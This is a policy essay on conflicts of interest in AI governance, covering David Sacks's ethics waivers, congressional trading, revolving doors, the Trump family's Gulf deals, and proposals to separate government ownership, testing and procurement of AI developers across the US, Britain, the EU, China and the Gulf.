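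| | Full-time official | Special government employee | Member of Congress | President and vice-president |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Public for senior posts | Often confidential | Public | Public |
| Section 208 | Applies | Applies | Exempt | Exempt |
| Lobbying after leaving | One or two years' limits for senior staff | One year's limit for some | No lobbying Congress for one year (House) or two (Senate) | Two years' limit for the vice-president only |

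A definition reproduced in OpenJurist's *18 USC 202* exempts the president, the vice-president, members of Congress and federal judges from section 208. One reason for exempting the president is that nobody else can sign a bill or command the armed forces if the president steps aside. The exemption means Trump's calls to Nvidia's Jensen Huang in November could not have breached section 208, whatever Trump owned.

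The STOCK Act of 2012 bars members of Congress from trading on confidential information they get through their work, and requires them to report trades above $1,000 within 45 days. The usual fee for a late report is $200. Prosecutors have never charged a member of Congress under the act. Members can also vote on bills that affect companies they have a stake in, because Congress mostly leaves the decision to abstain to each member.

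### The waivers for David Sacks

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025 and remained a partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. He received separate waivers for crypto and AI. The crypto waiver, which White House counsel David Warrington signed on 5 March 2025, has the clearer figures.

Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks. Weiss (2025) reported in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* that Sacks kept stakes in two private companies, BitGo and Lightning Labs, worth about 2.5% and 1.1% of his total assets. Such stakes are hard to sell quickly. Warrington reasoned that the stakes were "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of Sacks's services, according to a letter from Senator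 Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025).

The waiver let him work on rules for the whole crypto industry, but it would not cover a decision about BitGo alone. Its operative sentence, quoted in The Lever's *Trump issues ethics waiver for his AI crypto czar*, covers "particular matters of general applicability".

Measuring a stake against an official's wealth lets the richest officials keep the largest stakes, though it makes some sense because a billionaire may care less about $1 million than a clerk does about $30,000. According to Warren's letter, Sacks's private crypto stakes came to less than 3.8% of his investment assets. If those assets were worth $1 billion, the stakes could have been worth up to $38 million, about 1,500 times the $25,000 that an ordinary official may hold without a waiver. The public cannot calculate the actual value because the government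 has not released the total value of his investment assets.

Sacks later said that the ethics office had approved his waivers and found no conflicts of interest among his firm's investments. Warren's letter casts doubt on this. According to the memo she quotes, the agency, in this case the White House, makes the decision after consulting the ethics office. Trump had fired that office's director a month earlier. A waiver permits an official to act despite a conflict, so it does not show that there was none, and Warrington acknowledged that Sacks's work could affect the value of his investments.

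The AI waiver appeared online in June 2025. According to Axios (2025), it described Sacks as selling his holdings in major AI developers and data centre companies, including xAI and Meta. He had been advising on AI since January, but his lawyers deny that he lacked ethics clearance for part of that time. The White House could have approved the waiver before it appeared online, so the publication date does not show whether he lacked clearance.

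On 30 November 2025 the New York Times published "Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends". The investigation counted 708 technology investments that David Sacks still held, 449 of them with ties to AI, according to TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest ‘Hit Piece’ a ‘Willful Misunderstanding’*. His filings labelled only 11 of those 449 as AI companies and the other 438 as software or hardware makers. Almost every software company now advertises some AI, so the figure of 449 may exaggerate his exposure. The filings omitted the value of his remaining stakes and the dates of his sales, which makes it very difficult to tell whether he profited.

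The Times linked these holdings to policies Sacks had supported, including looser controls on chip exports, a large chip deal with the United Arab Emirates and a law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict* (2025) details his lawyers' reply, which said that he had followed every step the ethics office required and that some of the claims about helping particular companies were "completely made up". Sacks wrote that the reporters had "strung together a bunch of anecdotes that don't support the headline." The Times stood by its reporting.

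Sacks also said that the job had cost him money, because he gave up hundreds of millions of dollars in promising investments. That is plausible, especially as he could not defer the tax on what he sold, but the criticism is about the investments he kept. In Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon issued in advance.

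On this evidence, Sacks had a large financial interest, but nobody has shown that he breached section 208, since the waivers permitted most of what his critics object to. Nor has anyone shown that his investments changed his advice. A man who believes in AI and dislikes regulation would probably invest in AI companies and argue for light rules, even if neither caused the other.

In September 2025 eight Democratic and independent lawmakers asked him for a list of the days he had worked, in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2025). The administration was then on its 167th business day, and he was limited to 130 days, or about two and a half a week. A day counts towards the limit if the adviser does more than trivial work, wherever he does it. Craft said he was dividing his weeks between Washington and California to stay under the limit, and the White House said it counted only days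 on which he did government work. Outsiders cannot check either statement without a published log.

Sacks left the post on 26 March 2026, saying his time as a special government employee had ended, Reuters reported. He became co-chair of the president's science and technology council, whose members include Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the investor Marc Andreessen, according to the Daily Signal. The council advises on technology in general, so Sacks's formal remit widened, though his job became less central.

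Sacks remained influential after he left his job as adviser. In May Trump postponed an order that would have created a testing regime for advanced models. *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Sacks and Zuckerberg had played a key role in lobbying against it. Trump signed a voluntary version in June. The postponement is better evidence that Sacks can change a decision than anything from his time as adviser, though it does not show that his investments shaped his view.

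In July 2026, *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*, by the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, listed the defence contractor Anduril and the AI coding company Replit among Craft's investments. It also reported that Craft had exited its investment in BitGo that year. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described Sacks as a top Trump adviser on AI, and in November he was attacking Dario Amodei's plan for regulation.

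### Soldiers, secretaries, legislators and the president's family

The same distinctions apply to other cases from recent years.

| Case | Interest | Breach of the rules | Changed decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks's AI and crypto investments | Shown | Not shown; he had waivers | Not shown |
| Detachment 201 | Shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Howard Lutnick's family firms | Shown for his family | Not shown | Not shown |
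| Pentagon cloud contract, 2017–2019 | Shown | Shown for two officials | The inspector general found no effect on the award |
| Nancy Pelosi's husband and Nvidia | Shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Marjorie Taylor Greene and Palantir | Shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Trump family and Abu Dhabi | Shown | Section 208 does not apply | Not shown |
| Elizabeth Kelly's move to Anthropic | A later job, not a shareholding | Not shown | Not shown |

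In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in Detachment 201, a new reserve unit created to advise it on technology. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Three days after the ceremony, the Pentagon announced its first agreement with OpenAI. Such an agreement takes far longer than three days to negotiate, so the timing proves little, even though it looks bad.

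Army Secretary Dan Driscoll and the recruits told the Wall Street Journal that they would not share information with their companies or join projects that could benefit them financially. Section 208 already requires much of this of officers, though not of enlisted soldiers. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, Crimes and Criminal Procedure* explains that some reserve officers count as special government employees while training. The protection is weaker for information, because an executive who spends weeks hearing what the Army lacks will still know it when he returns to work, and a rule about formal decisions does little to stop him using it.

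Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees chip exports and CAISI, used to run the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald. He agreed to give up his holdings when he took office and transferred his stake to trusts for his children. His adult sons now help lead the firm, whose affiliate Newmark arranges finance for data centres. His department says he has fully complied with his ethics agreement. That may well be right, because section 208 does not count the interests of adult children, so a secretary can obey the law while making decisions that affect his family's fortune.

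An older case involved a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, planned from 2017 partly to support military AI. The Pentagon chose Microsoft over Amazon. In 2020 its inspector general found that one official had worked on the purchase while owning more than $15,000 of Microsoft shares, and that another official had lied about his job negotiations with Amazon. The inspector general concluded that neither official had affected the award. Investigators could reach that conclusion because, unlike the journalists looking at Sacks, they had the power to read the procurement files.

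Legislators' trades attract more attention than officials' because legislators' filings list each trade. In July 2022, shortly before Congress passed the CHIPS Act, Paul Pelosi, the husband of then House speaker Nancy Pelosi, sold about $4 million of Nvidia shares at a loss of $341,365. Her spokesman said she had no involvement in her husband's investments and that he sold to end misinformation about them. In April 2025 Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican on the House Homeland Security Committee, bought between $1,001 and $15,000 of Palantir shares. News soon emerged that Palantir had won $30 million of work from the immigration agency her committee oversaw. Greene said a financial adviser controlled her investments. No one has shown in either case that the member passed on confidential information or did the company a favour.

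The biggest sums involve the president's family. Its crypto company, World Liberty Financial, issues a stablecoin called USD1. In May 2025 the company announced that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, would use USD1 to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. World Liberty could earn interest on the dollars backing the coins. MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirates' national security adviser, and the firm has also invested in OpenAI and xAI. Two weeks after the announcement, the administration agreed to let the Emirates buy hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips. The New York Times investigated both deals and found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one in return for the other.

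The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that, four days before Trump's inauguration, a company backed by Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million, and that $187 million of the first payment went to Trump family entities. World Liberty called any link to the chip decision "100% false". Trump said he did not know about the investment and that his sons handled the business. The White House said he has no involvement in deals that would affect his constitutional duties.

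The payment does not prove that Trump's decision was corrupt, because there were policy reasons for selling chips to the Emirates, including keeping a rich ally away from Chinese suppliers. But the payment's size and secrecy make this the case that most needs an investigation with access to documents. The constitution forbids a president to accept payments from foreign states without Congress's consent. Courts have not settled whether the ban covers a share purchase by a sheikh's private company, and the Supreme Court ended earlier lawsuits over Trump's hotels in 2021 without deciding the ban's scope.

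### Moves between AI firms and government

Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of what is now CAISI when it signed its 2024 agreement with Anthropic. She joined the company in 2025. Tarun Chhabra, a technology official on President Biden's National Security Council, also joined Anthropic. Dardari (2026) argues in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* that the industry uses such hires to get lax regulation and lucrative contracts. But these hires did not protect Anthropic from the Trump administration, and may have made the company look more partisan. A company with few national security experts also has a legitimate reason to recruit former officials, because it needs their expertise.

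People also move from industry into government. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, came from Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to become a White House AI adviser and helped shape Trump's AI action plan. *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he would leave at the end of June to start an institution focused on AI policy. The institution's donors will matter more than his new title, since AI firms could fund it without employing him.

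Banning these moves would make it even harder for a government to hire people who understand frontier models. A rule against negotiating a job with a company while handling its business, as Druyun did, would hurt hiring much less. Section 208 already includes such a rule, but enforcing it depends largely on officials reporting their own conversations.

### Research on whether private interests change decisions

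Most studies of legislators' shares measure profits rather than votes. In *Capitol Losses* (2013), Andrew Eggers and Jens Hainmueller found that the portfolios of members of Congress trailed the market by an average of 2 to 3 percentage points a year between 2004 and 2008. This is little evidence of widespread insider trading, but the average could hide a few members who profited from inside information.

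Shang-Jin Wei and Yifan Zhou's *"Captain Gains" on Capitol Hill* (2025) compares the trades of legislators who became congressional leaders with those of similar colleagues who did not. The two groups performed alike beforehand, but after the promotions the leaders did better by 47 percentage points a year. Companies whose shares the leaders bought also won more government contracts afterwards. Few legislators become leaders, so a handful of lucky investors could account for part of a gap this large. A leader might also buy shares because a contract is coming, without having influenced it.

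Votes are harder to study because members often invest in industries that employ their constituents. Ahmed Tahoun and Laurence van Lent tried to separate personal interest from constituents' interests in *The Personal Wealth Interests of Politicians and Government Intervention in the Economy* (2019). They found that members with more of their own wealth in financial companies were more likely to support the 2008 bank rescue, after adjusting for other influences such as campaign donations. But researchers can adjust only for what they can measure, and trust in banks, for example, may lead a member both to invest in them and to want to save them.

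Simon Weschle's *Politicians' Private Sector Jobs and Parliamentary Behavior* (2024) provides stronger evidence of causation by following the same British MPs as they took and left outside jobs. Conservative MPs, whose party was in government, asked about 60% more written questions while they held such a job. MPs can use these questions to get information useful to an employer, though questions are much less powerful than votes.

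The best evidence on officials' moves to private employers comes from *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), a study by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann of American patent examiners who later joined law firms. Examiners granted roughly 13% to 18% more patents to the firms that eventually hired them than to other firms, and some of this leniency extended to other potential employers. The researchers could make this comparison because patent offices handle thousands of similar applications. No one could do the same for the few people who decide on export licences for frontier models.

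Job prospects can also make officials tougher. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and colleagues followed 336 lawyers at the stock market regulator through 284 civil cases. Those who left for firms that defend companies against the regulator had generally pursued their cases more aggressively, perhaps to advertise their skill. Lawyers based in Washington, however, showed signs of leniency. An AI tester who hopes for a job at OpenAI could likewise impress the company by finding a dangerous flaw, if someone outside the agency hears about it.

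Former officials are valuable partly because of the people they know. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists' expertise had not changed, so clients had evidently been paying for access to the senator. The study cannot show whether that access got the clients better laws.

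These results make it reasonable to restrict officials' financial holdings and job negotiations without proof that a particular official is corrupt. But even with an effect as large as the one for patent examiners, most decisions would have been the same without it.

### Reform bills

Congress has considered several bans on trading by its own members. They differ mainly in whether members could keep what they already own.

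| Bill | Main change | Last known step |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Insider Trading Act | Members, spouses and dependent children could not buy individual shares, and would have to announce sales in advance | A House committee approved it in January 2026 |
| Restore Trust in Congress Act | Members and close family would have to sell individual shares | Supporters tried to force a House vote |
| HONEST Act | A ban that would also cover future presidents and vice-presidents | A Senate committee approved it in July 2025 |

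Trump endorsed the Stop Insider Trading Act in his February 2026 address to Congress. It is the weakest of the three bills because it would let a member with $1 million of Nvidia shares keep them and still vote on chip exports. Forcing members to sell would remove that financial interest, though opponents say it would discourage people with successful businesses from running for office. None of the bills seems to have become law by early December 2026, a month before this Congress ends.

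Trading bans for legislators would not have applied to Sacks. Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury proposed a separate bill in 2025 to tighten the rules for special government employees who serve for longer periods. Public Citizen, a consumer group, wants Congress to radically reform or abolish special government employee status, according to Common Dreams' *David Sacks financial conflicts mean he can no longer credibly serve*. Abolition would also shut out scientists who can spare a few weeks a year to test a model. A narrower law could keep the status for them and require anyone who advises on a whole industry to publish the value of each remaining stake, the date of each sale and a log of days worked.

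## Keeping the roles apart

An official who owns Nvidia shares can remove the conflict of interest by selling them, but no single official can remove the conflict when a department owns part of an AI developer, buys its models and tests them for danger. The usual remedy is to divide those jobs among bodies that cannot give each other orders. Governments have tried this with nuclear power, oil, banks and arms exports, with mixed results.

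### Separate agencies and arm's-length owners

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, offers the fullest official advice. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024) advises governments to separate the body that owns a company from the bodies that regulate its market and make policy for it. The commentary extends this separation to any part of the state that might be the company's customer. The guidelines also advise governments to put their shares under a single owner, hire independent outside auditors, and let competitors go to court without fear of reprisal.

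The guidelines are not binding and would not cover a 5% stake in OpenAI. They apply to companies that a state controls, usually through a majority of the votes, although a golden share with strong vetoes can also count as control. They also focus more on fair competition than on safety. Their reasoning still applies to a small stake in a developer, because an owner who also writes the rules has the same conflict of interest, even with less money at risk.

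American nuclear power is the classic case of separating promotion from regulation. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear plants and licensed them. Congress abolished it and gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members serve fixed terms. The split has lasted half a century, but the commission's independence has weakened. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson, without giving a specific cause.

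Offshore oil is a closer parallel to taking a cut of chip sales. The Minerals Management Service collected billions of dollars a year from oil companies and also inspected their rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, a presidential commission found that the pursuit of revenue had undermined safety. The interior secretary split the agency into three, but all three still answered to him. He made the change by order, which a successor can reverse without Congress's approval.

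A holding body can keep a government's shares away from ministers and regulators. When the Federal Reserve Bank of New York rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, the terms entitled the government to almost 80% of the votes. The New York Fed was AIG's lender and also supervised banks, so it arranged for three trustees to hold and vote the shares for the benefit of the Treasury. The trust lasted until 2011, and the government later sold its AIG shares at a profit. However, the New York Fed chose the trustees, and two of them had held posts there.

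British bodies that hold the government's shares in companies have failed both by letting ministers interfere and by leaving them too distant. In 2008 the government set up a company, UK Financial Investments, to manage its shares in rescued banks. Ministers still put pressure on the Royal Bank of Scotland, and in 2013 a parliamentary commission described the company as a fig leaf for direct government control. Ministers kept too far away from the state-owned Post Office. Prosecutors, mostly from the Post Office, used evidence from its faulty accounting software to convict more than 900 people who ran its branches. In 2010 a minister turned down a meeting with their leading campaigner, citing the government's arm's-length relationship with the Post Office.

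### Passive shares, published criteria, audits and courts

A government can also own shares without voting them. American law forbids federal agencies to vote the shares in the Thrift Savings Plan, the retirement scheme for federal employees, which holds roughly $1 trillion and mostly follows market indexes. Officials therefore cannot use the plan to replace a company's directors, but they can still argue about which index it follows. In May 2020 the plan's board postponed a move to an index that included Chinese companies, after the Trump administration objected.

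Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Such a broad holding still gives its owner a reason to resist rules that affect all the largest companies, as equal stakes in every AI developer would. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions while it reviewed the rules. Ministers feared that they could force the fund to sell its shares in companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet over their work for Israel. The pause had a respectable investment reason, but it also meant that Norway relaxed a rule when the rule threatened its biggest holdings.

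Published criteria limit officials who have a motive to approve a request. Britain's trade department used to both promote and license arms exports, under public criteria that forbade sales where there was a clear risk of serious violations of the laws of war. Campaigners used those criteria to challenge sales to Saudi Arabia. In 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that ministers had acted unlawfully by not assessing whether Saudi forces had already broken those laws in Yemen. The criteria and the court made the department give reasons, but ministers resumed licensing in 2020 after making the assessment and calling the possible violations isolated incidents.

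Outside auditors can find problems that a department would rather not look for. When Congress funded the 2008 bank rescue, it created a special inspector general, whose investigations led to more than 300 criminal convictions. But most inspectors general are vulnerable because they work inside the executive branch, where the president can dismiss them. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. GAO, Congress's auditor, is safer because a president cannot dismiss its head.

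Courts are the most independent check but among the slowest. Anthropic waited more than five months for a final ruling in California and more than six in Washington. The outcome can also depend on how judges read a single phrase. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) describes Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent as a narrow reading of the 2018 law. In her view, the law's history concerned hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. The majority read the law more broadly.

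### Britain, the European Union, China and the Gulf

| Place | Who tests or regulates models | Public money | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The AI Security Institute, by agreement with developers | A £500 million fund for British start-ups, with £140 million added in the 2026 Budget | The prime minister, who can move or merge these bodies |
| European Union | The AI Office, which can seek fines | €20 billion planned for very large computing centres | The European Commission, then the EU's courts |
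| China | The Cyberspace Administration, which registers models | A 60 billion yuan AI fund set up in 2025, beside larger chip funds | The Communist Party leadership |
| Gulf states | No authority over American developers | Abu Dhabi's MGX has a $49 billion fund, partly from outside investors | Washington, which can block investments and chip exports |

Until July 2026, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology did most of these jobs itself. It housed the AI Security Institute and ran the Sovereign AI Fund. It also signed non-binding agreements with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI and Google that July. OpenAI's agreement covered both using its models in public services and sharing security information with the institute. This gave a company that wanted sales a reason to give the institute's testers generous access, but it also gave officials who wanted the technology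 a reason not to upset the company.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished the department in his first week. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. The people who test frontier models now share a department with those who want civil servants to use them. The Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung would also advise the prime minister's AI taskforce on security. This should get warnings to the prime minister quickly, but it also gives one of the institute's leaders a part in a strategy that the institute's findings might disrupt.

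The Sovereign AI Fund has clearer internal boundaries. Ministers set its mission, budget and appetite for risk. Narayan (2026), the minister responsible for AI, told Parliament in the written answer *Sovereign AI Fund* that an independent committee makes most investment decisions through a state-owned company, whose board may decide exceptional cases. Narayan added in another answer that the managing partner, who chairs the committee, steps aside where personal interests arise. Both answers date from May, before the department that owned the company ceased to exist.

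The boundaries are weaker in the support the fund offers. The UK Sovereign AI Fund advertises investments of up to £10 million, free time on state supercomputers, fast-tracked visas, and awards and contracts of up to £10 million. The state could be a start-up's shareholder, supplier and customer at once, and a competitor would struggle to tell whether the start-up won a contract on merit. According to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026), the two funds invested in November in Agon, which is building a "virtual battlefield" for testing military AI. The Ministry of Defence is an obvious potential customer.

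These are small investments in small companies, and the institute mostly tests much larger American developers that the fund does not back. Gifts from those developers may matter more. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would support a new state biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the laboratory's £100 million of public money. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value, and the laboratory is separate from the institute, which received another £120 million of public money in the same package. But the government now risks losing credits if it falls out with either company.

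The European Union has the strongest regulator of the four. Since August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, so a company can estimate in advance whether the toughest duties will apply. The AI Office is in the same Commission department that promotes public computing centres. This conflict of interest is milder than owning shares in a developer, because a computing centre can serve many developers and does not lose value when one of them pays a fine.

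In the EU, member states own shares in AI firms, while the Union makes the rules. Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, was an early investor in Mistral, France's leading developer. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for the general-purpose models that companies like Mistral build. France may have done so simply to help a national champion, regardless of its stake. The rules still became law, with some concessions, because France was one government among 27. Splitting ownership and regulation between levels of government therefore seems to work better than splitting them between offices in one ministry.

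European rules offer developers less help in a dispute like Anthropic's. Constantin notes that the EU's AI Act exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes, and argues that a European developer refusing a military use could not appeal to a regulator. That is broadly right, although European procurement law lets companies challenge many decisions about defence contracts.

China combines the roles deliberately. Companies must register public generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration, which had approved 302 of them by the end of 2024. In 2021 a state-backed company took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. An investment fund under the Cyberspace Administration part-owned the state-backed company, so the regulator helped choose a director of a business it regulates. The arrangement speeds up decisions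 and gives the state inside knowledge of the company. A Chinese developer that disagrees with its regulator has no independent court to turn to, and the same party leadership oversees the regulator, the investors and the judges.

The Gulf states own stakes in frontier AI firms but do not regulate them. The UAE's MGX joined a $20 billion investment round for xAI in January 2026, then co-led rounds of $30 billion for Anthropic in February and $122 billion for OpenAI in March (Ya Libnan, *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever*, 2026). Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November, and MGX put its paper gain on the company at about $20 billion, according to Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026). Qatar's state fund has also invested in Anthropic more than once (Zawya, *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*).

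Abu Dhabi also needs American licences for advanced chips, and developers with a Gulf shareholder may be more willing to support Abu Dhabi's requests. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, contrasts Anthropic's warnings about repressive governments with the stake one such government holds in the company. Dario Amodei had already responded to this concern in 2025, when he wrote to staff that it was difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. That may justify taking the money, but he does not address what the investor will want later.

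### A worked case with a 5% stake

Suppose the American public owns 5% of a developer worth $1.4 trillion, a stake worth $70 billion. The Pentagon also pays the developer up to $100 million a year, and CAISI tests its models. OpenAI floated a similar idea in July 2026. Moon reported that the shares would go to "US sovereign funds," which leaves unclear who would run them. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, noted that the idea raised questions about regulatory conflicts.

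If the Commerce Department held shares in an AI developer, as it does in Intel, one secretary would be responsible for the stake, the staff who test the developer's models and the developer's export licences. Congress could legislate a better arrangement.

| Job | Who does it | Limit on that body | Who could still overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting the shares | Trustees with fixed terms | They vote in the same proportions as the other shareholders | The president, if he can dismiss them |
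| Testing models | CAISI | It takes no money or instructions from the trustees or the Pentagon | The commerce secretary |
| Seeing test results | CAISI, the developer, officials who must respond, and committees of Congress in confidence | The trustees see nothing before the public does | Intelligence agencies, by classifying the results |
| Signing contracts | Pentagon contracting officers | They ignore the public's shareholding | The defence secretary |
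| Reporting to Congress | The trustees, CAISI and the Pentagon, each to a different committee | None may edit another's report | The White House, which can review what agencies submit |
| Checking the accounts | GAO | It cannot order changes | Only Congress |

Suppose CAISI finds that the developer's newest model can break into the control systems of power stations. CAISI tells the developer and the commerce secretary. It doesn't tell the trustees, which also stops the government from trading on secret information. If the share price later falls 5% on the news, the public loses $3.5 billion on paper, but the people who manage the public's shares have no power over the model's release.

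The Pentagon may want a model because it can hack into power stations. CAISI can report the danger, but it cannot stop the release. The commerce secretary might try to stop it, but the president could then side with the Pentagon. The Pentagon's National Security Agency also tests models and could classify its findings.

The separation is weakest here. The trust deals reasonably well with the $70 billion stake, which would otherwise give the government a reason to release a dangerous model, but it does nothing about the much smaller contract. A military customer can have an urgent reason to want such a model, and it answers to the same president as the testers.

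Congress could narrow the gap by requiring CAISI to send its findings to the relevant committees on the day it sends them to the secretary. It could also require CAISI to publish a summary within 30 days unless a named official signs a statement explaining the delay. The president could still release the model, but he would know that members of Congress had read the warning.

### What separation costs

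Separate bodies take longer to agree, and in an emergency each may wait for another to act. In 1997 Britain decided to move bank supervision from its central bank to a new regulator. During the 2007 run on the bank Northern Rock, the regulator, the central bank and the Treasury shared responsibility, and a parliamentary committee later criticised the lack of clear leadership. Britain returned most bank supervision to the central bank in 2013. A dangerous AI model could require a decision within hours, so any law that divides the roles should also name one person to make that decision.

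Reorganising also slows policy work. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026), a consultant who works with the British government said he had given up on getting anything done for at least a month or two. Another consultant, Rachel Coldicutt, said people working on technology policy would need to speak to three times as many people as before. Ball warns that Burnham may have spread AI policy so thinly that nobody can grasp it. Some of this disruption is ordinary and will pass, but the extra meetings may be permanent.

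Separation can also cut testers off from useful knowledge. Military users may discover faults in a model months before CAISI does, and a rule against all contact would stop them from telling its testers. The OECD says that separating ownership from policy need not prevent necessary coordination. For AI, the simplest approach is to share information about a model's faults freely with the testers, but record and publish any request that they change a threshold, a date or a finding.

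The most serious objection is that one president controls all these agencies, so their separation is only formal. In February 2025 Trump ordered even the independent regulatory agencies to submit significant draft rules to the White House for review. Three months later the Supreme Court let him keep dismissed members of two labour boards out of office while their cases continued. Fixed terms might therefore protect the trustees in the worked case less than the wording suggests. Parliamentary systems have the same problem. Burnham, for example, moved Britain's testing institute without passing a law.

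### Congress and the courts as the real check

Some people conclude that dividing up the executive branch is a distraction, because the real checks are outside it. There are good arguments for this view. A president cannot dismiss a senator or a federal judge. Congress can refuse to pay for a programme, and a single district judge stopped most of the measures against Anthropic within three weeks of its lawsuit. An administration with one agreed position is also easier to hold responsible, since officials cannot blame each other's agencies.

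Courts and legislatures depend on records that others create. Judge Rita Lin could see that the wrong official had written the Pentagon's risk assessment of Anthropic because the department's regulations gave that job to its intelligence office. Without that division of duties, she would have had one less reason to doubt the decision. A court also does not hear a dispute if the company settles it, and a committee cannot ask about a classified test it has not been told about.

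Internal separation is therefore worth having even if a president can override it, because he usually has to dismiss someone, sign an order or leave a legal requirement unmet, which a judge or a committee can then examine. Separation works badly without that outside scrutiny. The government divided the Minerals Management Service only after an explosion had made clear to Congress and the public how much harm the conflict between its roles could do.

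### A test for any new deal

A reader can ask these questions when a government announces a purchase, a stake or a special permission for an AI firm:

- Who is the lowest-ranking official who can give orders to both the regulator and the body that owns or buys? A department head is a worse answer than a president.
- Could a competitor read the published criteria and work out whether it would get the same terms?
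- If testers find a danger, does anyone outside the executive branch learn of it by a fixed date?
- Who votes the shares, and can a minister tell them how?
- Could an official undo the separation by signing an order, or would it take a law?
- Has the regulator ever made a decision that cost the government money or kept it from using a product it wanted? One such decision is better evidence of independence than any organisation chart.
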